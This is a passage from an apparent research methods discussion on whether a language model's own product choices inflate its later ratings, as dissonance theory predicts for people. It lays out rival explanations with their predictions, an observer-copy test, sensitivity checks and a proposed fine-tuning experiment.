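| The choice only reveals a preference (selection artifact) | The model's own choices produce equal spread whether it chooses before or after the second rating, and inserted choices produce none |
| Comparing the products changes the ratings | Ratings move after a comparison without a choice, and the inserted answer makes no difference |
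| Naming a product raises its rating | The rating rises just as much when the model names the product to send back |
| The choice is evidence about the products | Another model's choice has as much effect as the model's own, and a coin toss has none |
| The choice is evidence about the chooser's tastes | The model's own choice has more effect than another's, and an observer who reads the conversation predicts the same spread |
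| The model favours a product because it chose it | The model's own choice has more effect than another's, and more than an observer predicts |

Self-perception and self-justification, the last two rows, are the hardest to tell apart because both predict a larger effect for the model's own choices. In the observer test, the researcher shows a fresh copy of the model the same conversation, describes it as another assistant's, and asks how that assistant would rate the two products. If the spread is 0.7 after the model's own choice and the observer also predicts 0.7, inferring tastes from the choice is enough to explain the result. If the observer predicts 0.3, the remaining 0.4 needs another explanation, which may just be that a model is more cautious when it describes someone else.

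A result in the last row would fit dissonance theory better if the extra spread were larger after close choices than after easy ones, larger for dissimilar products than for similar ones, and smaller when the prompt ordered the model to pick a particular product. The result should also hold across many prompt wordings, since Cummins and colleagues' objection applies to any effect found with one pair of prompts. Even then, the experiment would show only that the model behaves as the theory predicts for people, because none of these measures detects discomfort.

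Several explanations may be partly right. If the model's own choices produced a spread of 0.9 when they came before the second rating and 0.3 when they came after it, the artifact would account for 0.3 and something about choosing would account for the other 0.6. If inserted choices also produced 0.6, the effect would not require the model to have made the choice itself. If they produced only 0.2, making the choice might matter, but the researcher would first have to check whether the model had resisted the inserted answers.

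A spread of zero when the choices are visible would count against all the explanations in which a choice changes the ratings, provided the test could have detected a spread. To check this, the researcher can add a sentence to the prompt that should plainly change a rating, such as a statement that the model loves toast. If the toaster's rating does not change, either the scale is too coarse or the conversation is not affecting the ratings.

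All of these effects would end with the conversation. To look for something closer to a lasting change in liking, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on conversations in which it chose the toaster and another on conversations in which it chose the lamp, and then ask both for ratings in fresh contexts. Training can install a preference. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk-aversion value of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 afterwards on choices the model had not seen in training. But they trained the model directly on the preference they wanted. Comparing the two copies' ratings would show whether training on a record of choices also raises a model's ratings of what it chose.
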